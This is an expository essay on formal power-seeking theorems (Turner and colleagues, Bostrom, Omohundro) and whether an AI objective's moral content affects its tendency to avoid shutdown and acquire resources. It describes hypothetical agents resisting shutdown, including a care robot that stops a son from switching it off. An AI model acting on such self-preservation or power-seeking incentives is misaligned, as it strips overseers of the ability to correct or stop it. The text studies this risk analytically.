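# Power-Seeking Theorems and Whether the Content of a Moral Objective Matters

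## The argument that moral content matters little under strong optimization

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same means. A machine that proves theorems and a machine that relieves poverty would both achieve more with more computing power, and neither could achieve anything once switched off. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) put the claim forward informally in 2008. Mathematical versions, called power-seeking theorems, followed, most of them since 2021. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; published version 2021) contains the best-known result, which is that in many model environments, for most goals an agent could have, the agent does best by keeping its options open and avoiding shutdown.

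If nearly every goal leads a capable machine to seek power, and machines that seek power are dangerous, then it may matter little whether designers give a machine a utilitarian goal, a Kantian one or one with no moral merit. This ethical conclusion depends on several steps beyond the mathematical results.

### Objectives, rewards and policies

The theorems are about reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, adjusts its behaviour according to the scores it earns. The agent might be a robot that looks after an elderly woman at home. At any moment, the robot and its surroundings are in some *state*. In one state, for example, the woman is asleep in her chair and the robot is in its dock with its battery half full. The robot can take one of several actions in each state, and each action leads to a next state, either with certainty or with some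 probability. A *policy* is a rule that determines which action the agent takes in each state.

An *objective* is whatever scores the agent's choices. It may be numerical, like a *reward function*, which gives every state a number, or a *utility function*, which gives every outcome a number. Suppose the robot's reward function gives one point for each hour the woman is free of pain and zero for any other hour.

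The *discount rate*, written γ, settles how much later rewards count. It lies between 0 and 1, and a reward that arrives *t* steps from now counts for γ^t of its face value. (A high discount rate in this literature therefore means patience, the reverse of the usage in economics.) If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the value of its policy is

V = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

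or the expected value of that sum where chance plays a part. A policy is *optimal* if no other policy has a higher value.

Now suppose the woman's son reaches for the off switch, and that without the robot she would be free of pain in only half of the hours to come. With γ at 0.9, an unbroken run of pain-free hours is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 points, and a future with the robot off is worth 5. If the robot can stop the son without losing any points, stopping him is the better policy. With γ at 0.99, the two futures are worth 100 and 50 points, so the incentive to stop him grows as the robot gives more weight to future hours. The robot has this incentive even though its reward function concerns only the woman's pain and doesn't mention the robot's survival.

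### From Omohundro's drives to Bostrom's two theses

The informal version of this argument goes back to *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008), which set out to refute the assumption that AI systems with harmless goals will be harmless. Omohundro's standard example was a chess-playing robot. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he argued that a robot can't play chess while it is off, so it assigns very low utility to any action that leaves it off and will act to prevent that. Similar reasoning applies to resources. Space, time, free energy and matter help with almost any goal, and the goal of playing chess includes no penalty for hurting people to get them.

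Omohundro meant this to hold for any sufficiently powerful system, whether its builders used neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. He used an argument from economics to explain why such a system would maximize something. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste its fuel. A machine able to inspect and rewrite itself would have reason to remove such flaws, and in the limit, he argued, it would behave as though it maximized expected utility. It would also protect its utility function, since a book-loving agent that let someone turn it into a book-burning one would then work against its original goals. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and defined them as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", which leaves room for a design that counteracts them.

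Four years later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and split it into two theses. Under the first, the orthogonality thesis, intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can ...", so in principle almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean only skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A very intelligent machine might therefore have no final goal except to count the grains of sand on a beach. He allowed for marginal exceptions, such as a mind too simple to hold complicated goals, or one with an urgent desire to become stupid.

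The orthogonality thesis does not depend on scepticism about morality. Bostrom observed that even if there are moral facts that move every fully rational being who grasps them, a machine could be superb at choosing means and still lack whatever faculty grasps such facts. The thesis concerns which goals are logically possible, not how easy they are to install. Bostrom thought it probably easier, technically, to build a machine that values only the digits of pi than one that values human welfare. *Arguing orthogonality published form* defends a narrower thesis that bears more directly on engineering. It argues that if people can build human-level AI, they can build it with an extremely broad range of goals, and that the same is true of any superintelligence they could build directly or indirectly.

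Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that some means raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed five: self-preservation, keeping one's present final goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and acquiring resources. He preferred to speak of reasons rather than drives because "drive" suggests an inner urge, and an agent can pursue a means without one, as people do when they file tax returns to stay out of trouble.

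Even an agent with a modest goal may keep acquiring resources. One that aims only to make 32 paperclips could do so after making the last one, to keep rechecking the count, as long as its goal doesn't penalise further checks. An agent that behaves well at first may not continue to do so. A machine that computes pi might cooperate with people while that yields more digits, then turn on them once it expects to get more by destroying them. But Bostrom also named conditions that weaken the tendency to acquire resources. An agent may not find extra resources worth acquiring if it lacks technology that makes them easy to use, or if it is surrounded by rivals of similar strength.

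Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that power has little explicit role in either of these early texts. Later writers classed the items on Bostrom's list as forms of power, reasoning that staying in existence, holding resources and knowing more all help an agent achieve its goals, whatever they are. The theorems concern power in this broad sense.

### Optimization strength and moral content

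Two machines can differ in how well they pursue an objective or in what the objective is. *Optimization strength* is how close an agent comes to the best available result by its own objective. *Moral content* is what is right or good according to an objective. A clumsy care robot and a superb one differ only in strength if they share the same reward function for the comfort of the woman they look after. Two superb robots differ in content if one is scored on her comfort and the other on whether it always tells her the truth. Strength is not quite the same as Bostrom's intelligence, since a very clever agent could still settle for a result well short of the best.

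If Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is true, intelligence will not supply good values by itself, so somebody has to put them in, and the choice of values seems very important. But if his convergence thesis is true of nearly all values, that choice begins to seem unimportant, because the machine will pursue the same means whichever values it has.

How much the content of a moral objective matters affects where people choosing a machine's values should direct their effort. If it matters a lot, it is worth years of work to decide between an objective that promotes welfare and one that respects rights, and to specify the chosen objective precisely. If it matters little, the work should go into limiting optimization, by building less capable systems or systems that stop well short of the best result they could reach.

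Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue formally for limiting AI capability. They assume that human preferences are too complex for designers to avoid a *misspecified objective*, one that differs from the objective they meant. They give the example of a humanoid robot. If an untrained neural network controls it, the robot falls over and lies there, useless and harmless. A superintelligent robot maximizing an arbitrary reward function would instead rearrange the world to suit that function, probably with catastrophic results. Neither robot has any information about what people want, so the difference in outcome comes from competence.

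Marklund and colleagues prove that, under their stated conditions, virtually any fixed objective that scores outcomes leads to catastrophe once the agent is capable enough, and that limiting capability to the right degree both averts the catastrophe and yields valuable results. Content can still matter in principle, because an objective with enough information about human preferences would be safe, but designers would have to supply a prohibitive amount of it. The paper treats separately objectives that evaluate actions directly, as when developers train a system to imitate people. In its argument, catastrophe results from error in the objective, whereas the argument from the power-seeking theorems is supposed to work even for an objective that contains no error.

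### The argument in five premises

This argument differs from a better-known one about power-seeking by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, which Thorstad (2026) reproduces in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Carlsmith's premises are that powerful AI agents will become feasible and that people will have strong incentives to build them. He also assumes that aligned agents (roughly, ones that want what their makers want them to want) will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive to deploy, and that some of the misaligned ones will seek power over humans on a scale that permanently disempowers humanity. In Carlsmith's argument, content matters a great deal, and designers are likely to get it wrong. The argument examined here is more radical because it would apply even to designers who got the content right.

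1. In suitable environments, most objectives make power-seeking optimal.
2. Strongly optimizing agents act as the theorems describe.
3. Moral objectives are of the kind that the theorems count.
4. The power in the theorems is power whose pursuit harms others.
5. What holds for most objectives can be expected of the moral objective that designers give an agent.

Therefore, under strong optimization, the moral content of an agent's objective makes little difference to whether the agent seeks power at other people's expense.

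The conclusion is about whether a machine would seek power, not how it would use it. A machine devoted to human happiness would presumably do different things with a planet under its control than one devoted to paperclips. A defender of the argument can accept this and reply that people would have lost control of their future in both cases.

Only the first premise is mathematical. For example, an agent might have a choice between accepting shutdown, which leads to one final outcome, and continuing to run, which leads to one of nine others. Shutdown is the best choice only if the objective ranks its outcome at least as high as each of the other nine, and there are many more ways to rank one of the nine highest. The word "suitable" refers to the conditions an environment must meet, and "most" has a technical sense that differs from "probably".

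The second premise connects optimal policies with machines that somebody might build. Turner and colleagues treat optimal policies as a reasonable formal stand-in for highly intelligent agents, though they note that real systems rarely learn optimal policies. Thorstad finds a further gap in Bostrom's wording, between the claim that power would help an agent reach its goals and the claim that the agent will pursue power. He writes that money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

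Moral objectives enter the argument at the third premise. Turner and colleagues count reward functions, which assign numbers to states of the world. Tarsney, working in a different framework, counts utility functions over final outcomes. "Reduce suffering" fits either format fairly easily. A prohibition on lying concerns what the agent itself does, and the argument covers it only if it also fits the format being counted.

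The fourth premise requires cases in which one agent's gain in power is another's loss. Power in the theorems is roughly the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and some gains in it harm no one, as when a person learns a second language. Turner and colleagues conjecture that for very patient agents, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of everyone else in the environment, but they say they do not yet formally understand if, when or why such policies disempower others. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) offers an informal argument for the link between seeking power and harming humans: almost anything in the environment can serve as a resource, a misspecified goal without further constraints gives an agent reason to take the environment apart, and humans need that environment to live. The amount of power an agent pursues also matters, since even wanting a monthly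 salary is a modest form of seeking power. Thorstad stresses that an argument for catastrophe has to show that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

The fifth and last premise applies the result about the whole population of objectives to a single objective. Tarsney explains why anyone would count objectives: a randomly generated utility function represents complete ignorance of what an agent wants, and someone that ignorant has no reason to favour one outcome over another. Turner and colleagues similarly hold that, without prior information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to reward power-seeking when their conditions are met. Designers who choose a moral objective are not choosing at random, so the fifth premise has to extend this expectation to an objective chosen for its content.

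## What the theorems prove about power and most reward functions

An example with ten outcomes contains most of the mathematics behind the first premise. An agent chooses between shutting down, which leads to one final outcome, and continuing to run, which lets it pick any one of the other nine. All ten outcomes are permanent, and chance plays no part.

### Counting objectives over ten outcomes

Suppose an objective gives the ten outcomes ten different values, say the whole numbers from 1 to 10. There are 10! = 3,628,800 ways to assign them. Shutdown is the best choice only if its outcome gets the 10, which leaves 9! = 362,880 ways to assign the rest. In the other 3,265,920 cases, or nine in ten, the agent does best to keep running.

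Swapping values gives the same ratio, and this method also works in larger environments. In any assignment that gives shutdown the 10, swapping shutdown's value with that of a running outcome gives that outcome the 10, which makes running best. Doing this separately with each of the nine running outcomes produces nine running-favouring assignments from one shutdown-favouring assignment. Each running-favouring assignment comes from exactly one shutdown-favouring assignment, which can be recovered by swapping the 10 back to shutdown, so the ratio is exactly nine to one.

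The count does not depend on what the outcomes are. The nine running outcomes could be nine ways of arranging a warehouse or nine cures for a disease. Fewer objectives favour shutdown because it is one outcome against nine, and the count would be the same if shutdown were the most sensible of the ten. An objective that gives shutdown the 10 is still coherent, and an agent that optimized it would let itself be switched off. Such an objective is a *minority objective*, one that the theorems cover but that favours the option with less power.

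Ties weaken the result. An objective might only rule out one disaster, giving it a value of 0 and each of the other nine outcomes a value of 1. There are ten versions of this objective, one for each outcome that could have the value 0. If that outcome is shutdown, the agent has to keep running. If it is one of the nine running outcomes, the agent can get 1 by either running or shutting down. Running is strictly better in one version and shutdown in none, but nine of the ten versions permit shutdown.

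### Visit distributions and POWER

Most environments are more complicated, because an agent may collect rewards along the way, go round in circles or end up somewhere by chance. *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), the draft that became the 2021 paper, therefore models the agent's surroundings as a *Markov decision process* (MDP) with finitely many states and actions and a rule for what follows each action. The draft allows only one next state for each action, while the published version also allows several, each with some probability. Both leave the reward function unspecified, so that one can study what happens when it varies and the environment stays fixed.

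A policy followed from state s produces a *visit distribution*, a list of how much discounted time the agent spends in each state:

f(γ) = e(s₀) + γe(s₁) + γ²e(s₂) + …

Here e(sₜ) is a list with a 1 for the state the agent occupies at step t and a 0 for every other state. If chance is involved, f is the average of such sums. Suppose an agent moves from state A to B to C and then stays in C. With γ at 0.9, it spends 1 unit of discounted time in A, 0.9 in B and 8.1 in C. These add up to 10, as they do for every policy at that discount rate. The policy's value is the sum of each state's entry multiplied by that state's reward. Choosing a policy thus amounts to choosing one list from the set available at s, which Turner and colleagues write as F(s).

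They then define the POWER of a state, in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*(s, γ) is the value of the best policy starting from s, and E is the average over reward functions drawn from a chosen distribution. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and cannot change that reward. The factor in front converts the discounted total to reward per step. For example, a constant reward of c from the next step onward has a discounted total of γc/(1 − γ), which the factor turns back into c. POWER is therefore a weighted average, over many possible goals, of the future reward per step that an agent can secure from s.

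Let each state's reward be an independent random number, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. In a terminal state, which the agent can never leave, every future step brings the same reward. The average of that reward is 1/2, so a terminal state has POWER 1/2. Now take a state that only leads on to two places, in either of which the agent can stay for good. The agent will pick the better one. The chance that both rewards fall below t is t², so the average of the larger reward is

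∫₀¹ (1 − t²) dt = 2/3

With n places to stay, the same calculation gives n/(n + 1). In the ten-outcome example, shutdown has POWER 1/2, and the state the agent reaches by choosing to keep running has POWER 9/10.

The POWER value of 9/10 equals the share of objectives that favour running, but only because the rewards are uniformly distributed. If high rewards are likelier than low ones, so that the chance of a reward below t is t², the two POWER values rise to 2/3 and 18/19, while the share that favours running stays at 9/10.

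Delay reduces POWER. If the agent must first pass through a corridor of ℓ steps with no choices in it, its POWER at the entrance is

(1 − γ^ℓ) × 1/2 + γ^ℓ × (POWER at the far end)

Distant options give little power to an agent that discounts heavily. If a ten-step corridor leads to the nine outcomes in the running example, POWER at the corridor's entrance is about 0.64 when γ is 0.9 and about 0.86 when γ is 0.99.

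Turner and colleagues considered an older measure, information-theoretic empowerment, which is how far an agent's actions can determine the state it observes n steps later. In a deterministic world, it equals the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach by then. They object that n is arbitrary and that the measure can miss control over a whole course of events. They describe two environments with equal empowerment at every n. POWER is higher in the one where the agent can choose an early state and a late state independently than in the one where it has to trade one against the other.

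POWER also gives odd results because it assumes that the agent always finds the best policy. For example, there is a policy under which a person buys the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to conclude that the person has the power to win. Turner and colleagues sketch a variant that uses the best policy the agent knows of instead. Under this variant, an agent can gain power by learning as well as by moving to a better state.

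### Orbits and the meaning of "most"

Both POWER and the chance that an action is optimal depend on the distribution from which reward functions are drawn. In one environment from the 2019 draft, two routes are equally likely to be optimal under uniform rewards. Under the lopsided distribution just described, one route's chance of being optimal rises to about 54 per cent when γ is 0.5. If a theorem covered only one distribution, critics could object that the distribution had been chosen to suit the conclusion.

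The published version avoids this by comparing each objective only with rearrangements of itself. The *orbit* of a reward function is the set of all reward functions made by rearranging its rewards among the states. If ten outcomes have ten different values, the orbit contains all 3,628,800 assignments. The objective that rules out one disaster has an orbit of size ten, and an objective that values every outcome equally has an orbit of size one.

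Let f₁ and f₂ be two quantities to compare, such as the POWER of two states. Then "f₁ is at least f₂ for most objectives", written f₁ ≥_most f₂, means that in every orbit

(number of members with f₁ > f₂) ≥ (number of members with f₁ < f₂)

Equal numbers satisfy this definition, so "most" can mean as little as an even split. The ten-outcome example, where only one objective in ten favours shutdown, far exceeds that minimum. The definition also doesn't specify how likely each member of an orbit is, so a designer can deliberately pick the one objective that favours shutdown without contradicting it.

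Turner and colleagues define orbits for probability distributions over reward functions, to allow for uncertainty about an agent's goal. A single reward function is the case with no uncertainty. Some distributions stay the same when the states are rearranged, such as one that draws each state's reward independently from the same uniform distribution. The orbit of such a distribution has only one member, so an inequality that holds for "most" members holds for that distribution.

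The main results of the 2019 draft concern distributions of this symmetrical kind. One example is a grid from a standard textbook, with eleven states where the agent can stay. If one of these states represents shutdown, the optimal policies for ten-elevenths of reward functions avoid it when the agent is patient enough. This holds for any continuous distribution, as long as each state's reward is drawn from it independently. If the agent will end up in the shutdown state unless it takes some precaution, then taking that precaution is optimal for the same ten-elevenths of reward functions, however complicated it is.

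### From more options to more power

The published theorems compare sets of visit distributions. One set contains a *copy* of another if swapping the labels of states in pairs turns every member of the second set into a member of the first. Proposition 6.6 concerns the POWER of two states, s and s′:

If F(s) contains a copy of F_nd(s′), then POWER(s, γ) ≥_most POWER(s′, γ) for every γ from 0 to 1.

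F_nd(s′) contains only the visit distributions from s′ that are strictly best for some reward function. The rest are redundant, just as half a serving of chocolate with half a serving of bananas is never strictly better than a full serving of whichever food a person prefers.

The proof generalizes the ten-outcome swap. Suppose s′ has more POWER than s under some distribution of rewards. After the label swap is applied to those rewards, an agent can earn at least as much from s as it could from s′ before, because the options at s include a copy of those at s′. It can earn no more from s′ than it could from s before, so s now has more POWER than s′. Making the same swap twice restores the original rewards, so the swap pairs each distribution in the orbit that gives s′ more POWER with a distinct one that gives s more. The distributions that give s′ more POWER therefore can't outnumber those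 that give s more.

Proposition 6.9 moves from states to actions. Let F_a be the set of visit distributions available at s to an agent that takes action a there, and F_b the set for action b. If F_a contains a copy of F_b, then for every γ from 0 to 1:

- average POWER after a ≥_most average POWER after b, provided that the agent cannot return to s after taking b;
- P(a is optimal at s) ≥_most P(b is optimal at s), provided that the agent can reach the states beyond a and b only by taking those actions, or equivalent ones, at s.

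An agent must choose between two doors, each of which opens onto a corridor and locks behind the agent. The left corridor leads to one room where the agent can stay, and the right corridor leads to three. If we swap the labels of the two corridors, and swap the label of the left-hand room with that of one right-hand room, the left-hand options become a subset of the right-hand ones. Going right therefore tends to gain POWER and tends to be optimal, however patient the agent is. The reverse inequalities fail for any γ strictly between 0 and 1, because the right-hand side also has rooms with no counterpart on the left.

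This proposition doesn't cover the ten-outcome example if the agent must pass through an extra state, in which it is running but has not yet chosen, to reach the nine running outcomes. The path to shutdown has no such state, so no relabelling makes the two sets of paths match. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, the result then depends on how patient the agent is. When γ is close to 0, only the next state matters, and shutdown and the extra state are equally likely to have the higher reward. When γ is close to 1, the extra state hardly matters, and running is best for about nine reward functions in ten.

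Theorem 6.13 deals with this patient case. In the limit as γ approaches 1, (1 − γ)f(γ) gives the share of time that the agent spends in each state over the long run. Turner and colleagues call this a *recurrent state distribution* and write RSD(s) for the set of those available from s. A policy is *average-optimal* if it earns the highest long-run average reward. Let D and D′ be two subsets of RSD(s). If D contains a copy of D′, and if the long-run patterns in D and D′ share no states with the other patterns that are strictly best for some reward function, then

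P(D) ≥_most P(D′)

where P(D) is the probability that an average-optimal policy ends up in D. The proof again swaps labels, and the condition about shared states keeps the swap from changing the value of anything outside the comparison.

Corollary 6.14 applies this to shutdown. Let x be a state in which the agent can be sure of ending up for good, and suppose that there is at least one other such state. Then

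P(any long-run pattern except staying in x) ≥_most P(staying in x)

If there is a third such state, the reverse inequality fails. The corollary applies to the ten-outcome example when x is shutdown, but it guarantees only a majority, whereas a direct count gives a ratio of nine to one.

Pac-Man, the video game in which ghosts chase the player's character through a maze, is another example. Each state is a screen of the game. When a ghost catches Pac-Man, the game stops for good on a screen that shows the final position. A reward function can assign any rewards to the screens, regardless of the game's usual score. If a ghost is just to Pac-Man's left, going left leads to one final screen, while turning away keeps many others within reach, so for most reward functions an average-optimal policy avoids immediate death.

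Pac-Man can also circle the maze for ever, which complicates the count. In the 2019 draft, Turner and colleagues first ignore the loops available if Pac-Man survives. Even when only final screens are counted, more reward functions favour survival than death, and including the loops can only add to that number.

The corollary concerns where an agent ends up, not how it gets there. A robot may cross the middle of a room on its way elsewhere, even though few reward functions make that the best spot to stand forever. Shutdown is different because the agent can't leave it, so an agent that ends up anywhere else has never been shut down.

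### Which environments qualify

All these results assume a finite environment that the agent can observe in full. They cover only reward functions over states, not objectives that score whole histories of actions. The requirement that one set of options contain a copy of another is demanding, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that a randomly generated MDP is unlikely to meet it. They expect environments with a regular layout to be more likely to meet it. For instance, a building with three similar rooms offers three similar sets of options.

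One critic argued in forum discussions of the paper that the theorems apply less widely than readers of the paper and the blog posts about it would think. According to the critic, the theorems generally don't apply where actions have random effects, may not apply where the agent can go in loops, and don't apply at a state where the agent can take a reversible action. All three objections have some mathematical basis, but some limit the theorems more than others.

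Suppose the agent in the ten-outcome example can reach shutdown for certain, but whenever it aims at a running outcome it has a 1 per cent chance of landing in another one. Corollary 6.14 no longer applies, because no relabelling turns a certain outcome into a 99-to-1 mixture. But the majority that favours running shrinks only slightly, since shutdown becomes the better choice only where its value is so close to that of the best running outcome that the 1 per cent risk outweighs the difference. For an objective with one outcome worth 1, one worth 0.999 and eight worth no more than 0.5, the share of the orbit that favours running falls from nine in ten to eight in ten.

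More randomness weakens the result further. If the agent has no control, so that keeping it running gives each of the nine outcomes an equal chance, running is worth the average of those outcomes' values. When the values 1 to 10 are assigned to these outcomes and shutdown, shutdown is better whenever its value is 6 or more, which is the case in exactly half of all assignments. The majority for running therefore depends on the agent's control over which outcome it gets, and a large number of outcomes is not enough. A defender of the theorems can fairly say that an environment that almost has the required symmetry should almost obey them, as in the 1 per cent case, but Turner and colleagues do not prove this in general.

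Loops can keep the theorems from applying even without randomness. Suppose one door leads to three separate rooms, and a patient agent can stay in any of them. Another door leads to a loop of four rooms that the agent must keep circling. An objective that gives 1 to a single room and 0 to the other six has an orbit of seven versions, one for each room that could have the 1. The loop is better in the four versions where the 1 falls on it, since the agent then earns 1/4 per step on average instead of nothing, and the separate rooms are better in the other three. But if the objective gives 0 to a single room and 1 to the other six, the separate rooms are better in four versions and the doors tie in the other three. So neither door is better for most objectives in the theorems' sense. Tarsney similarly finds, in his own framework, that power doesn't always rank an agent's options, and that this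 may limit how much one can predict from the claim that agents pursue power.

Corollary 6.14 is less exposed to this problem because it compares staying in one state forever with everything else the agent could do, including moving in loops. If that state is shutdown, every loop that avoids shutdown counts as an alternative.

A reversible action violates one of the conditions in Proposition 6.9, which requires that the agent be unable to return after taking b. But a patient agent gives up little power by taking an action it can reverse in one step. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can each reach the other in one step, their POWER differs by at most (1 − γ)/γ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. This bound is about 0.01 when γ is 0.99, and it approaches zero as γ approaches 1.

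The paper's formal claim still holds. Turner and colleagues claim that certain symmetries in an environment are sufficient for optimal policies to tend to seek power, and each theorem specifies the symmetry it needs. They also claim that such symmetries exist in many environments where someone can shut down or destroy the agent. This second claim is a judgement about the world, and the critic was right that it doesn't follow from the proofs. It is most secure for shutdown, since Corollary 6.14 requires only that the agent be able to guarantee either shutdown or one other permanent state, whichever it chooses. It is much less secure for acquiring resources, where one has to show that a rich agent's options contain a relabelled copy of a poor agent's options. The restrictions also matter for later work because, as Thorstad notes, most later power-seeking theorems build on the same model.

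### When seeking POWER is a detour

The definition of POWER does not by itself guarantee that optimal policies tend to seek it. Turner and colleagues show this with a small environment in which the agent first goes either north or north-east. Under independent uniform rewards and in the limit of perfect patience, north leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and north-east to one with POWER 2/3, yet north is optimal with probability 1/3 and north-east with probability 2/3.

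Turner's blog post *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* illustrates this structure with a story that his co-author Rohin Shah suggested. A school-leaver can go to college, which leads to either of two careers, or to trade school, which leads to a third career but also lets her go on to college. Because trade school keeps all three careers open, it has POWER 3/4, while college keeps two open and has POWER 2/3. But each career is best for a third of all reward functions. For the two-thirds that favour a career requiring college, she does better to enrol at once than to spend time at trade school first. Trade school is the better first step only for the third that favour the trade.

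The measure counts two careers toward trade school's POWER even though she could already reach them by a shorter route. A state's POWER doesn't depend on how the agent got there, whereas the best action depends on what else the agent can reach from its current state. Proposition 6.9 doesn't apply, because the path to college through trade school is one step longer and no relabelling removes the extra step. Theorem 6.13 does apply, and it correctly implies that a patient agent tends to end up in one of the two college careers, but it doesn't determine which route the agent takes.

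Turner wrote the post to correct his earlier interpretation of the results, after Shah and Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher, pointed out a flaw in it. He conceded that the example rules out any theorem that agents seek out whichever future states hold the most power. The first premise is therefore weaker than it sounds. It holds at forks where the options on one side match and exceed those on the other, but it doesn't imply that an agent will go out of its way to collect power wherever it is available.

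### What Turner and colleagues leave unproved

In the published paper, Turner and colleagues caution that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. They note that learned policies can differ from optimal ones and that many real tasks are only partly observable.

In the 2019 draft, Turner and colleagues also considered whether power-seeking might be optimal for most goals drawn from a neutral distribution but rarely for the goals people would plausibly give a machine. This question bears directly on moral objectives. They suspected that optimal power-seeking would not be rare among plausible goals, because a deactivated agent earns no reward for cleaning a room, creating a vaccine or making coffee. But their examples reward the agent every time it does the task, so more running time always means more reward. An objective that a single cup of coffee could satisfy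 would be a harder test. They left the question for later work.

They drew a practical conclusion about the burden of proof. If most reward functions lead a patient, optimal agent to seek power, then anyone who builds something close to such an agent needs a specific reason to believe that its reward function will not lead to a bad outcome. This is a much more modest claim than that the choice of reward function makes little difference, since a designer could meet the burden by choosing well.

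Turner later came to think that the theorems had little practical relevance. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a blog post presenting them to a wider audience, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". In a similar note on *Seeking Power is Convergently Instrumental in a Broad Class of Environments*, he objected that reward functions are not goals and that real-world policies are not optimal. He wrote that, in practice, reward usually serves to update the network that produces the policy.

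## What optimization strength adds, and what it does not

Turner doubted that the theorems matter in practice partly because real-world policies are not optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), which he had co-written a year earlier, partly answers this objection. It extends the results from agents that always find the best policy to a much wider class of decision procedures. This supports the second premise, that strongly optimizing agents act as the theorems describe, because an agent no longer has to be perfect for the theorems to apply. But the wider class also includes procedures that hardly optimize at all, so the majority in favour of staying on must come from something other than optimization strength.

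### Retargetable decision procedures

Turner and Tadepalli treat a decision procedure as a function of a parameter θ, which is usually an objective but can be any setting that affects the choice. Let A be a small set of outcomes, such as shutdown, and B a larger set, such as the nine running outcomes in the ten-outcome example. Then f(A | θ) and f(B | θ) are the probabilities that the procedure picks an outcome from A and from B, respectively.

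A procedure is *simply retargetable* from A to B if there is one rearrangement φ that reverses every choice of A (Definition 3.3):

if f(A | θ) > f(B | θ), then f(A | φ·θ) < f(B | φ·θ)

Here φ·θ is the parameter after the rearrangement. A maximizer in the ten-outcome example meets this definition because φ can be any swap of shutdown with a running outcome. If a decision rule is simply retargetable, then in every orbit at least as many members favour B as favour A.

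Definition 3.5 asks for n rearrangements, φ₁ to φₙ, that meet three conditions:

1. Each one turns every parameter that favours A into a parameter that favours B.
2. The new parameters are still ones that the procedure accepts.
3. Two different rearrangements never produce the same parameter, even from different starting points.

Theorem 3.6 then states that in every orbit

(number of members that favour B) ≥ n × (number of members that favour A)

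The proof works by counting the members of an orbit. Suppose m of them favour A. Applying φ₁ to these produces m different members that favour B, because a rearrangement never maps two parameters to the same one. Applying φ₂ produces another m, and the third condition ensures that none of these repeat the first m. After all n rearrangements, there are at least n × m members that favour B. In the ten-outcome example, n is 9, which gives the nine-to-one ratio.

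The 2021 theorems guaranteed only a majority, whereas this result adds a ratio. As a consequence, according to Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the proportion of parameter settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the amount of power at stake.

The definition of retargetability covers some procedures that ignore how good the outcomes are. Turner and Tadepalli imagine Pac-Man with three possible outcomes: death, a cherry or an apple. A maximizer avoids death in four of the six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. A procedure that picks an outcome at random avoids death two times in three, whatever the objective. It is only trivially retargetable, because it never favours death and so there is no choice to reverse. Another procedure takes a number from 1 to 6, unrelated to the value of the outcomes, and chooses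 death only if the number is 1. The only procedure on their list that does not meet the definition is one that always chooses death.

They also prove a result about a learning agent. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player starts on a platform with five possible actions, one of which is climbing down a ladder. A simple learning algorithm tries the actions, records the reward for each and settles on the one with the highest estimate. In each orbit, the members for which the algorithm is more likely to settle on one of the other four actions than on the ladder outnumber those for which the reverse is true by at least four to one.

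This last result also shows how much depends on what an objective assigns values to. Suppose the player will die unless it takes the ladder. Most reward functions over its first action lead it to do something else and die, but most reward functions over where it ends up make the ladder the best choice, because the player can reach more places if it stays alive. The theorems therefore predict self-preservation for agents whose choices can be redirected from one final outcome to another. Turner and Tadepalli consider agents that can be redirected only from one action to another less worrying, but also less useful.

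### The same average for strong and weak optimizers

A *satisficer* chooses at random among the options that reach some threshold. A *quantilizer* chooses at random from the best fraction of its options. Jessica Taylor, an AI safety researcher, proposed quantilizers in 2016 as a safer alternative to maximizers. Satisficers and quantilizers both optimize less strongly than maximizers, so one might expect them to accept shutdown more often.

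On average over an orbit, they do not. In the table, each rule chooses among the ten outcomes, whose values are 1 to 10 in some order.

| Rule | Average value obtained | Chance of shutdown if its value is 10 | Chance of shutdown, averaged over the orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | 10 | 1 | 1/10 |
| Quantilizer (best three outcomes) | 9 | 1/3 | 1/10 |
| Satisficer (any value of 6 or more) | 8 | 1/5 | 1/10 |
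| Random choice | 5.5 | 1/10 | 1/10 |
| Minimizer | 1 | 0 | 1/10 |

The satisficer, for example, finds shutdown acceptable in half of all assignments. In those assignments four running outcomes are also acceptable, so it picks shutdown one time in five, or one-tenth of the time overall. The quantilizer has shutdown among its best three outcomes in three assignments out of ten. When it does, it picks shutdown one time in three, which also comes to one-tenth overall.

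The same result holds for any rule that always picks exactly one outcome and treats outcomes only by their assigned values. Write p(o | u) for the probability that the rule picks outcome o under objective u. If we relabel the outcomes and move their values with them, the rule's choice moves too:

p(φ(o) | φ·u) = p(o | u)

Turner and Tadepalli prove this symmetry for every procedure that depends only on the expected utilities of the options. Let φ swap shutdown with one of the nine running outcomes. Applying φ to every objective in the orbit only reorders them, so averages over the orbit do not change. The average probability of picking shutdown therefore equals the average probability of picking that running outcome. This holds for each of the nine running outcomes, so all ten averages are equal. They add up to 1, so each is 1/10.

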